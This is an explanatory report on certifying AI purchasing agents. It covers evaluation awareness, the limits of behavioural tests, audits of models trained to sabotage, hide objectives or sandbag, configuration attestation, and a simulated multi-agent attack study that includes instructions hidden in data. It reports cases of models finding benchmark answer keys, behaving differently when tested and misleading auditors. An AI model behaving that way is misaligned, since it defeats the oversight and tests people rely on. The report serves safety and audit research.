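Developers already publish test results with no failures. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0% of cases. A drop of that size is good evidence of a real improvement on the test. A certificate based on this result would need to state the number of trials, since 100 trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%. It would also need some reason to think that Astra behaves the same way outside the test.

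### Agents that recognise a test

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out from the style of some questions that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, and had then found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one case of a wider pattern and collects other measurements. Anthropic's researchers found internal signals consistent with test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of runs in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that it suspected a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that internal analysis suggested Claude Mythos Preview had considered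 the possibility of a test without saying so in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite.

A model's unprompted remarks about being tested are a poor measure of how often it recognises tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would suggest that the newer model recognised tests less often.

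Reading a model's internal activity might reveal when it treats a prompt as a test, but Donnelly and colleagues found current methods inadequate. They trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it identified a prompt as a test, and to leave any mention of testing out of its written reasoning. They then applied three families of detection methods that had no information about the sign's meaning. None could reliably predict when the sign would appear, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

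The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's clean record. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo Research, which tested the model, as saying that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment either way, because the model recognises tests more often. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to hide its abilities, the company would probably fail to catch it. OpenAI also acknowledges in its system card, the safety report published with the model, that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

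Still, a model can recognise a test and behave no differently. OpenAI and Apollo found that reasoning about being tested had a clear effect on scheming, meaning covert action against a developer's or user's wishes. A model acted covertly more often when they suppressed this reasoning and less often when they inserted it. Donnelly and colleagues mention other experiments on open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on the answers. So a certifier has to measure the effect for each agent and each kind of behaviour.

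Vishwarupe and colleagues define a quantity for this purpose. Choose a behaviour and a rule for scoring it. Let P_T be the average score when the agent performs a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and P_D the average score for the same tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The *Evaluation Differential* is

ED = P_T − P_D.

A difference in behaviour counts under the definition even if the model is not "aware" of anything and is responding to the formatting of test questions for some trivial reason.

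An average over both kinds of context cannot reveal this difference. Suppose an agent scores 1 when it protects the card number and 0 when it does not, and half the runs come from each kind of context. Agent A always protects the number in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while Agent B protects it half the time in both. Both average 0.5, but A's differential is 1 − 0 = 1 and B's is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. More runs would only confirm the same average. Most actual tests are even less informative, because they use only test-like contexts, where A would get a perfect score.

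The proof leaves the certifier a remedy, which is to score the two kinds of context separately. How much this can matter is clear from another hypothetical case in the paper. Tests find that a model schemes in 5% of runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence indicates that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, so that the differential is −20. Then

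P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%.

In the test, the model appeared to stay well within the claimed limit, but in use it far exceeds it. Any suppression of the behaviour by more than five points during testing would have been enough to make the model appear to comply.

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn this into an audit protocol called TRACE:

1. The auditor writes the claim in measurable form, with the behaviour, the scoring rule, any threshold, the intended use and the version of the model.
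2. The auditor builds test-like and use-like contexts and asks independent raters to tell them apart, which helps to find cues that give a test away.
3. The auditor gathers whatever evidence is available of test recognition, from the model's behaviour, its words and, if the developer permits, its internal activity.
4. The auditor reruns the tasks in the use-like contexts and estimates the differential, then removes the suspicious cues one at a time to see which of them matter.
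5. The auditor rewrites the claim to fit the result.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results still support a claim that it *can* do something they showed it doing. They give weaker support to a claim about how often it does something in ordinary use, and the auditor may have to withdraw a claim that the rate stays under a threshold. If nobody can imitate ordinary use convincingly enough to measure the effect of recognising a test, the auditor has to report that the effect is unknown.

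The protocol's inventors have so far applied it only to published accounts of past incidents, none of which included a full comparison with ordinary use. They also concede that developers could train models to ignore the cues that auditors look for. A more basic problem is that if the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, it can choose contexts in which its model behaves well. For the purchasing agent, company X's own order records would be a better guide to ordinary use, at least for orders from company X.

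### Two agents with the same test record

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents the sceptics' case as a general theorem. According to the theorem, no test of a given design can distinguish two agents that behave identically in every interaction the test includes but differently in some it leaves out, however the results are analysed.

In the proof, the probability of a test record is the product of the probabilities of each message the tester sends and each response the agent gives, given what came before and any cues that a test is under way. Because the tester follows the same protocol with both agents and the agents respond alike, every possible record is equally likely to come from either one. No rule for reading the records can therefore tell the agents apart better than guessing.

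The result assumes that the test covers a finite set of interactions, that agents can respond to cues that go with testing, and that there are two agents that match throughout the test but differ elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, because a test can't separate agents that match throughout it. The theorem doesn't establish how common the misleading kind of agent is, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional limit, not a universal one. The paper also describes a small language model that Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned by ordinary methods. The model complied when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when those signs were only implicit. This shows that such agents are possible, at least when someone sets out to make one.

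The paper also contains a more constructive result. An agent that cannot tell a test from ordinary use cannot behave differently in the two. More precisely, let V be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any action or group of actions. Let I be the amount of information that the agent's observations contain about which of the two it is in. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If tests and use are equally common, I ranges from 0 nats, when the agent cannot tell them apart, to about 0.69 nats, when it always can. (Nats are the natural-logarithm version of bits.) The bound tightens slowly as I falls. At I = 0.005, under 1% of the maximum, it still allows a difference of ten percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.06 points, as small as the failure rate that 5,000 runs without a failure cannot rule out, requires a value of I below about 0.0000002. Real agents may differ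 far less than the bound permits. But realistic tests alone can only rule out large differences between test and use, and a certificate about card details is mostly about rare events.

### What auditors have managed to find

Santos-Grueiro concludes that certainty about an agent would require evidence beyond its inputs and outputs. Several research groups have given auditors such evidence, or at least wide freedom to experiment, and counted how often the auditors found a planted flaw.

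Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to review its reports and transcripts, and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

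Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, however, and the automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three. The auditor had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were scattered among thousands of transcripts. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the most alarming scores. A certifier that looks only at averages could miss evidence of a serious fault in its own records.

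Detection gets harder when models conceal what they do. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of text for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format. Against the models with the most resistant training, the investigator's success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

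A stronger investigator would probably do better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in an earlier contest, run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. But the investigator in *AuditBench* had an advantage over any real certifier because it knew there was something to find. Tools that gave it access to the models' internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting methods, and on the more resistant models they did worse, on average, than plain conversation.

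*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to certification. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were harmless, but the team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to draw suspicion. A second team had to identify the two sandbagging models. It had the models' full weights and could change any input, but at first it could not retrain the models.

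After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and said they were confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar had learned to imitate the mistakes of a real, weaker model, so its poor answers looked natural.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single answer restored Cedar's hidden ability, and this time they caught the model. They also correctly cleared one harmless model but wrongly cleared the other sandbagger, which they had caught the first time. In the end, two of their five verdicts were right. Taylor and colleagues think the team would probably have corrected two more verdicts with time to try the method on every model and test. They also warn that one team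 of auditors and ten models, half of them from an easier practice round, are too few to estimate a success rate.

In that game, skilled people trained the models to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer might. A developer who wants to know about its agent's faults gives the certifier an easier job, closer to the one in Anthropic's experiment. But a certifier can't always know which kind of developer it is dealing with, and a developer that needs the certificate to sell its product has a reason to prepare its agent for the tests.

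### A narrower claim

None of this prevents a certifier from signing a claim that is as limited as its evidence. Chan and colleagues already recommended that certificates contain only what people can feasibly know about an agent. For the purchasing agent, "does not disclose card details" could become something like this:

> Between 2 and 20 November 2026 we tested version 3.2 of this purchasing agent, running model M with the tools and instructions listed in the annex. We ran 5,000 simulated purchases, drawn at random from the scenarios in the annex, in which a web page or message tried to obtain the card number. The agent sent the number only to the approved payment page. For purchases drawn in the same way, its disclosure rate is below 0.06%, with 95% confidence. We also replayed 1,000 orders from company X's records, after removing every sign of a test we could find. The agent disclosed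 nothing. For orders like these, the rate is below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. We counted every run. We make no claim about other versions, models, tools or instructions, or about kinds of attack that the annex does not list.

This claim is consistent with the premises because it covers only situations like those in the samples, allows for some failures, and reports the results for ordinary orders separately. It also shares much of what makes control of a domain easy to certify. Whether the tests took place with these results is a matter of fact, and another certifier with the same access can draw a new sample and see whether the results are similar. However, if the model or its instructions are updated, the claim no longer covers the agent until somebody tests it again.

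Readers may well overlook the limits, as they did with the padlock. Vishwarupe and colleagues expect that developers will also reword their claims to avoid an unwelcome result, and that readers will have to notice the weaker wording. Their protocol therefore prints the original claim next to the restricted one. Company X would see "does not disclose card details" beside "below 0.3%" and could work out how many leaks the second claim allows. At 200 orders a month, a rate just under 0.3% would mean about seven leaks a year. The tests can't rule out that rate, though they don't show that the agent leaks that often, and company X might reasonably decide to keep the card number in a vault instead.

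## What can be proved about the agent that is running

The certifier tested one setup of the purchasing agent, so company X can rely on the results only if the agent that places tomorrow's orders still has that setup. Checking the agent's key can't confirm this, because the key stays the same when the setup changes.

### Hashing the configuration

A hash function turns any text or file into a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different string, and with a sound function nobody can find two files that share one. A certifier can therefore tie a test result to a configuration in four steps:

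1. Write out the model's identifier, the tools and the instructions in a fixed order and format.
2. Compute the hash of that text, put it in the certificate and sign the certificate.
3. Whenever the agent asks for access to something, have a program outside the model hash the current configuration.
4. Refuse the request if the two hashes differ.

Zhou designed a "capability-bound certificate" on this principle. A manifest lists each tool with its version, its permissions and a hash of its source code, and the certifier signs a hash of the whole manifest. A separate signed field records the model's provider, name and version.

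Suppose the purchasing agent's manifest lists two tools, one for searching catalogues and one for placing orders. Company X's vault makes a payment only if the hash of the agent's current manifest matches the signed hash. If an employee adds a browser so that the agent can compare prices, the hash no longer matches and the vault blocks the next payment. With an ordinary identity certificate, the payment would go through, since the agent still has the same owner and key. Somebody at company X then has to approve the browser and get a new certificate, preferably after new tests, because web pages are a new source of hostile text.

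The check takes very little time. Zhou measured about five microseconds to hash a manifest of ten tools. Reissuing certificates takes more work, since ten tools with weekly updates would require about 520 certificate operations a year. The certifier can reduce that number by approving a range of versions of a tool, but then the certificate also covers versions that nobody has tested.

The hash also misses some changes. For a closed-source tool, the manifest contains only a hash of the public description, so the tool's maker can alter the code behind it. Zhou's certificate has no field for the agent's standing instructions, although a certifier could easily add one. The most serious problem is the source of the current configuration. If the machine that runs the agent reports it to the vault, a dishonest operator can send the old list. The model field has the same weakness, because it records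 which model the agent is supposed to run.

### Three ways to show which model answered

Someone who doubts the operator's word can ask for evidence from the hardware, repeat the computation, or demand a mathematical proof of it.

| Method | Whom the relying party has to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, and whoever approved the software | A flaw in the chip can undermine every report |
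| Replay | Whoever repeats the computation, and the source of their copy of the model | Many models give different answers to the same prompt |
| Cryptographic proof | The cryptography, the proof software, and whoever vouches that the weights are model M's | Proving takes far more computation than answering |

**Hardware attestation.** Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated, encrypted area of memory that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key. A verifier checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with that of the approved software. The blog essay *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* says that such a report is evidence rather than a guarantee, and that its strength depends on how well the hardware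 protects the signing key. A thief who obtained that key could sign false reports. The essay also warns against confusing this kind of attestation with another, which shows only that a key was created inside secure hardware. An agent with such a key could still be running any model.

This protection now slows recent hardware only slightly if the system is well configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared identical workloads with the protection on and off. It reduced throughput by 1–3% on a well-configured system and by 30–40% with standard software settings. Tests of an older chip in *EnclaveX* (2026) suggest that the slowdown is larger for a machine that handles a few short requests at a time, as a small company's might. But company X probably rents model M through an API, so the model's provider would have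 to supply the attestation. Zhou found that most such services did not run on suitable hardware.

**Replay.** A verifier can give the declared model the recorded input again and compare the new answer with the original. Each check requires one extra run, so an auditor can limit the number of runs by checking only a sample. However, models often give different answers to the same input, even with the setting that always selects the most likely next word. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that the rounding of decimal numbers depends on details such as how the server groups requests, and that one changed word can change every word after it.

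Zhou measured how closely models reproduce their own answers, using 15,120 comparisons between pairs of answers from nine models and seven providers. The score was the share of positions at which two answers had the same character. This measure is strict because one extra word near the beginning shifts every later character. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest average against its own earlier answers, 0.987, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest average, 0.169. Answers from different models averaged 0.114. A replay would therefore easily expose a substitute for Haiku, but an honest operator of Kimi would often appear to have substituted another model.

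In another test, Zhou secretly fine-tuned three small open models to contain backdoors. Replaying ten prompts detected the substitution about 99% of the time, though Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could escape detection. Replay also proves less about chains of agents. If the purchasing agent relies on a price-comparison agent whose answers nobody can reproduce, a replay can confirm only that the purchasing agent correctly processed the answers it received.

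A verifier with its own copy of the model can do better by comparing the probabilities behind each word. According to *DiFR* (2025), such a method reliably detects a misconfigured model from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). If the provider also shares some of the model's internal activity, a single token can be enough. But a verifier who repeats the run through the provider's API learns much less, because a provider that had secretly replaced the model for everyone would pass.

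A provider can publish a commitment (a kind of hash) to its model's weights, and then prove cryptographically that a model with exactly those weights produced a given answer. The proof system turns each step of the computation into equations and lets the verifier confirm that they all hold without rerunning the model. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the verifier learns nothing else, so the weights can stay secret.

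Until recently, proving a run of a large model was impractical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters. Solberg can now prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proofs still take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover, which seems practical for a large purchase order but not for every message an agent writes.

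Solberg's system has other drawbacks. It needs exact whole-number arithmetic, so the provider has to serve a converted version of the model. On one test, the converted version's top-ranked next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Any certifier should therefore test the converted version. The proof is about 140 megabytes and is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model, and recommends the system for auditors and open models.

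Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. As Solberg describes it, it handles a model with 400 billion parameters and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes, but by default each proof covers only one token after a stretch of 1,024 tokens. It can also serve only a limited number of batches before the weights risk being exposed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial APIs that removes the batch limit by masking the weights anew in each proof.

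All of these proofs are about the text that a model produced. They don't show which tools the agent's software had or what that software did with the text, so the supplier would still need evidence about the rest of the configuration.

### Fourteen attacks on a simulated federation

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tested how much checks on identity and configuration help when agents come under attack. They simulated eight organisations, each with its own certificate authority (CA) and a team of five agents doing university office work such as admissions and financial aid. The organisations accepted each other's CAs without a common root. Together they used six frameworks for building agents, but the attacks involved only two organisations and two frameworks.

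The researchers wrote 14 attacks, each in five wordings, and ran every wording three times on five models, usually 75 trials per attack. A panel of five AI judges decided whether each attack had been stopped. Nguyen and Husain then added four layers of checks, one at a time:

- *Identity* requires a signature from the agent's key.
- *Trust* requires a current certificate from a recognised CA that vouches only for its own organisation.
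- *Attestation* compares the model, one of the tools and a hash of the instructions with the approved versions.
- *Policy* checks every attempt to read or write a database.

Overall, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% with no checks to 49%, 61%, 76% and finally 84%.

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all four layers | Layer meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% | Identity |
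| Stolen or forged certificate | 53% | 100% | Trust |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| Certificate issued for another organisation | 75% | 100% | Trust |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 100% | Trust |
| Swapped model | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
| Altered tool | 79% | 100% | Attestation |
| Altered instructions | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Repeat of a completed transaction | 15% | 75% | Policy |
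| Order to change another organisation's records | 15% | 71% | Policy |
| Bulk export by an insider | 96% | 81% | Policy, in part |
| Agent told to override its role | 44% | 67% | None |
| Private data combined from two offices | 31% | 32% | None |
| Instructions hidden in data | 51% | 52% | None |

Even without any checks, attacks failed when the model refused to go along. This never happened after a swap, because the substitute model did its job and could not detect that it was the wrong one. The apparent decline for insiders is probably noise, because Nguyen and Husain observed swings of 10 to 25 points in attacks that no layer addressed.

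The checks did little harm to normal work. The agents completed 91% of ordinary tasks without them and 92% with them, and a full set of checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

The overall figures are somewhat less reliable than the individual ones. For the expired certificates, the certificates issued for another organisation and the altered instructions, the researchers ran only the first condition and the one they expected to stop the attack, then inferred the other values from how the checks work. Excluding those three attacks, the share of attacks stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also among the models being tested, although the panel agreed on 96% of its votes. The check on the compromised partner refuses organisations already on a revocation list, so somebody must have discovered the problem first.

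The perfect scores for attestation need even more caution. The whole federation ran as one program on one machine, and the check compared values inside that program. It detected changes because no part of the program misreported what was running. The check also covered the agent about to answer a request, but a supplier wants to know about the agent that sends one. Nguyen and Husain have released separate software for checking the sender. The sender's CA signs the approved configuration, and every request carries a signed report of the current one. They did not run the 14 attacks against this software. The sender's own machine produces the report, so a compromised machine could still falsify it. Hardware attestation could help, but Nguyen and Husain have not built it in.

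Instructions hidden in data are the biggest gap. In this attack, a student's advising notes contained an instruction to output a string chosen by the attacker. The sender was genuine and the model, tool and instructions were all approved, so the attack passed the first three layers. Two of the models never resisted it, while another resisted 93% of the time. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones may resist better, but a certifier would have to establish that by testing how they behave. For the purchasing agent, the equivalent is the product page containing an instruction to ship toner to a stranger.

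### Claims that need no prediction

A certifier can certify what the surrounding software will allow, without predicting how the model will respond to such a page. The AgentBound framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) blocks forbidden actions at the boundary of the system instead of training the model to avoid them. Company X could have its payment software reject any delivery address that is not on a list. The hidden instructions might still fool the agent, but the software would stop it from sending the toner to the stranger.

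An enforced limit works only on the routes it covers. In Nguyen and Husain's experiment, the policy layer stopped only 71% of attacks that tried to make one organisation change another's records. The rule took effect only when an agent called one particular database function. Similarly, the rule against repeated transactions relied on a transaction number, which some models left out. The $500 limit would also fail if the agent had a second way to pay.

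Some companies also compare what an agent does with a signed statement of what it is meant to do. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes "behavior certificates" that list the tools, files and other resources an agent may use, with software to enforce the list while the agent runs. Despite their name, these certificates cover permissions. The developer can issue one, or the organisation that uses the agent can sign its own. Signing its own is reasonable for internal control, but an outside supplier would have little reason to believe that certificate. *A2AS* warns that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security.

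Wallarm's *Behavior Cert* describes a commercial version. The product monitors an agent's traffic and drafts a declaration from it, which a person then edits and signs. Later departures from the declaration trigger alerts, within seconds according to Wallarm. Drafting from observed traffic is convenient, but if the agent was already sending data somewhere it shouldn't, the draft will list that destination as intended, and the reviewer has to catch it. Alerts also come after the act, so they would help company X stop a second leak of its card number but not the first.

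### Proof that one action follows a written policy

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent should prove, before taking an action, that the action satisfies a written policy. The receiving system checks the proof and refuses the action if the check fails. It does not need to trust the agent or know anything about the model.

The first step is to turn the policy into arithmetic. Gabbay represents "true" by zero and "false" by any positive number. The statement *x* = *y* becomes (*x* − *y*)², which is zero only if the two are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of numbers that can't be negative is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if either factor is.

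For the purchasing agent, the policy might be that the stated total *T* must equal the prices *p* and *q* of the two items, and that either *T* is at most $500 or a manager has approved the order. Let *a* be 1 if there is an approval and 0 if not, and let *r* be 0 if *T* is at most 500 and 1 otherwise. The policy becomes

(*T* − *p* − *q*)² + *r* × (*a* − 1)² = 0.

An order for two items at $300 and $340 has a correct total of $640. If the agent reports that total and has an approval, the left side is 0 + 1 × 0 = 0, and the order is valid. Without the approval, it is 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the order fails. If the agent understates the total as $480 to get under the limit, the first term alone is (480 − 640)² = 25,600, so the order also fails.

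A supplier that could see all these numbers could do the sum itself. The cryptographic proof is useful when some of them are private, since it can show that suitable values exist without revealing, for example, company X's approval records. The policy must then also require something the agent can't invent, such as the manager's signature, because otherwise the agent could set *a* to 1.

Gabbay states that a valid proof does not show that the policy was good or that the software translating it was free of errors. The first limitation is a particular problem for policies about conduct. "The message does not contain the card number" is easy to write as a formula, but a message that spelled out the digits as words would satisfy it. The proposal is also at an early stage. Gabbay provides the mathematics and a certificate format, but not yet a practical implementation or measurements of the resources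 it would need.

### Audits inside protected hardware

Hardware attestation can also connect a test result to the exact model that earned it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for a developer who won't reveal its weights and an auditor who won't reveal its test questions:

1. The developer and the auditor each check the hardware's report on a trusted execution environment, and then send it their encrypted material.
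2. The software inside runs the test and produces a score.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the score and hashes of the weights, the test program and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model, another protected environment loads it, checks that its weights have the same hash, and returns each answer with a signed link to the score.

Company X would then no longer have to take the developer's word that the model in use was the one tested on 5,000 simulated purchases. But the signed score doesn't show how many earlier attempts the developer made, so the certifier would still need a way to count failed runs. The score also covers only the weights, so a version for agents would have to hash the tools and instructions too.

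The prototype ran a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's protected processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Most of the difference came from running without a GPU, and the protection itself roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times, and Asad and Grunseid's later measurements suggest it could now be far lower.

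Compression also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge, from 58.9% to 51.4%. The procedure lets a developer audit the compressed model and deploy the original, with a signed record that the compressed model was made from the original. A certifier should be reluctant to accept such an audit as support for a claim about rare leaks, because the two models evidently answer some questions differently.

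### Approved agents that misbehave

Even perfect evidence about an agent's configuration does not prove that the agent will behave safely. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can behave unsafely even when its model, configuration, credentials and tools have not changed. It may lose track of its task, misuse a tool, store false information in its memory, or interact badly with other agents.

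Configuration certificates can't easily cover an agent's memory. Zhou deliberately leaves memories and conversations out of the hash, because otherwise every new message would invalidate the certificate. After six months of correspondence with suppliers, the purchasing agent would have the same hash as on the day of the test, but its memory would contain a lot of new text, some of it written by people who want Company X's money. A certifier could allow for this by running some tests with copies of the agent's real memory and repeating them as the memory grows. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* suggests also using the agent's behaviour at work as evidence, without assuming that everything unexpected is a failure. For instance, Company X might suspend the agent's right to pay after it places an order to an unfamiliar address, and restore that right once a person has found out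 why.

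## Who decides which certifiers count

An order from company X's agent might reach a supplier with signatures from a certificate authority (CA), the maker of the chip the agent runs on, and the laboratory that tested the agent. But anyone can generate a key and sign certificates, so the supplier still has to decide whose signatures to accept.

People who browse the web almost never decide which certificate authorities (CAs) to trust, because the makers of browsers and operating systems have already decided for them. However carefully a CA checks its customers, visitors to their sites will see a warning until browsers accept the CA's root key as a trust anchor.

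### What a root program does

The root programs that choose these trust anchors also supervise and remove them. Google runs one for Chrome, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs another.

To join Chrome's list, a certificate authority (CA) must have passed at least one complete audit and must use a root key created within the last five years. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) also requires a CA to offer Chrome's users value that "exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion". Google measures this value mainly by use, such as how many websites present the CA's certificates and how often Chrome relies on them. A CA with few customers could therefore fail the test despite a clean record, because each CA on the list is one more organisation that could sign something false.

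Mozilla also weighs the risk to typical users, but through a public process. Anyone can comment on an application from a certificate authority (CA) during a six-week discussion. Mozilla charges no fee for inclusion, consults the public before it changes its rules, and lets a CA appeal to a committee. It does not promise to explain every decision to accept or refuse a CA.

Both programs require a full audit every year, with no gaps, for as long as the browser trusts the root key. Mozilla recently decided that the usual audit reports contain too little detail, and Wilson (2026), in *MRSP 3.1*, proposed changes to address the gap between auditors' general opinions and the practices they are meant to assess. For audit periods that begin in July 2027 or later, CAs that serve websites will need a second report describing what the auditors tested, how they tested it and what they found. Mozilla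 can request this report, but the CA does not have to publish it.

When a CA breaks a rule, it must report the incident on a public website, even if nobody seems to have been harmed. Other CAs can then look for the same fault in their own systems. A browser maker that loses confidence in a CA can remove it. Mozilla reserves the right to do this at any time and for any reason. In 2025, Google stopped accepting new certificates from two CAs, citing repeated compliance failures and unkept promises to improve (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025). Certificates that the two had already issued continued to work, which gave their customers time to move to other CAs.

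### Why CAs obey

Root programs work largely because they act for the relying party. Google says its program's only responsibility when responding to an incident is the safety and security of Chrome's users. Mozilla charges CAs no fee, so it loses no fee income when it removes one.

A browser maker can remove a certificate authority (CA) from its trusted list without the CA's consent. The threat of removal is credible because a website can usually get a replacement certificate from another CA within minutes. Browser makers publish their reasons, so outsiders can judge whether a removal was fair. Mozilla promises to publicise any removal that results from a breach of its policy.

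The threat of removal would be weaker against a laboratory that certifies how agents behave. If the supplier stopped accepting certificates from the laboratory that ran the 5,000 simulated purchases, company X would have to pay another laboratory to repeat them. A laboratory with hundreds of such customers could make many mistakes before anyone was willing to disrupt them all by removing it.

### A few companies decide for everyone

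Very few people have chosen the organisations that vouch for the websites they visit. Even browser makers don't always get to choose, since Apple's rules prevent Chrome on iPhones from using Google's list of trusted organisations.

Google has a more specific conflict of interest because it owns a CA, Google Trust Services. It writes the rules for that CA's competitors and can remove them from the most widely used browser. Google could more easily treat a competitor too harshly than favour its own CA, because websites want certificates that work in every major browser, and Mozilla or Apple could refuse Google's. Public incident reports make such treatment harder to hide, and CAs have some influence on the rules. According to Google's *Moving Forward, Together*, the company first proposed to remove root certificates after seven years, but extended the limit to 15 after hearing from CAs and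 studying data on how widely devices recognise certificates.

### When a state chooses the anchors

Governments have also claimed a role in this decision. In 2024 the European Union amended eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification. Article 45 now requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which link a site to a person or company and come from government-supervised providers. Browsers must display the owner's identity, and nobody may add mandatory requirements for the certificates.

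Under Article 45a, a browser maker may take precautions against such a certificate only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or the integrity of particular certificates. It must notify the European Commission, the supervisory body, and the certificate's holder and issuer. The supervisory body then investigates, and if it leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it must ask the browser maker to end the precautions.

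Browser makers and security researchers had protested before the law passed. Google's *Qualified certificates with qualified risks* (2023) argued that Article 45 would hinder browsers from enforcing security requirements. More than 300 experts signed an open letter, quoted in The Record, asking legislators to make clear that the article would not interfere with decisions about which keys to trust for web traffic. They feared that a government could have a CA of its choosing issue false certificates and use them to intercept its citizens' traffic, and that browsers would be unable to remove the CA.

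Supporters of the law replied that qualified certificates had existed since 2014 without any sign of mass surveillance. This answer was weak because browser makers had until then been free to reject the CAs that issued those certificates. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) notes that some participants in the dispute called the critics' arguments disinformation.

The Commission has since given the article a narrow reading. In a statement annexed to the European Parliament's *European Digital Identity Framework* (2024), it said that browsers must support these certificates only to display who owns a site, and can still apply their own criteria when they authenticate keys and set up encrypted connections. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which applies from 6 January 2027, repeats that browser makers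 keep this freedom. A statement or preamble does not bind a court as the article does. But if this reading holds, governments will supervise the certifiers that vouch for a site's owner, and browser makers will still choose the ones that vouch for its key.

### Convergence

In August 2011 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike proposed that users should choose for themselves. He thought the CA system lacked "trust agility". A user who lost confidence in a CA could remove it from the browser, but every site with a certificate from that CA would then stop working normally. His alternative, Convergence, replaced CAs with servers called notaries:

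1. The user chose several notaries.
2. When a website presented its certificate, an add-on in the user's browser asked the notaries about it.
3. Each notary checked the certificate in its own way, for instance by connecting to the site and comparing the certificate it received.
4. The add-on accepted the certificate if one notary, a majority or all of them agreed, depending on the user's settings.

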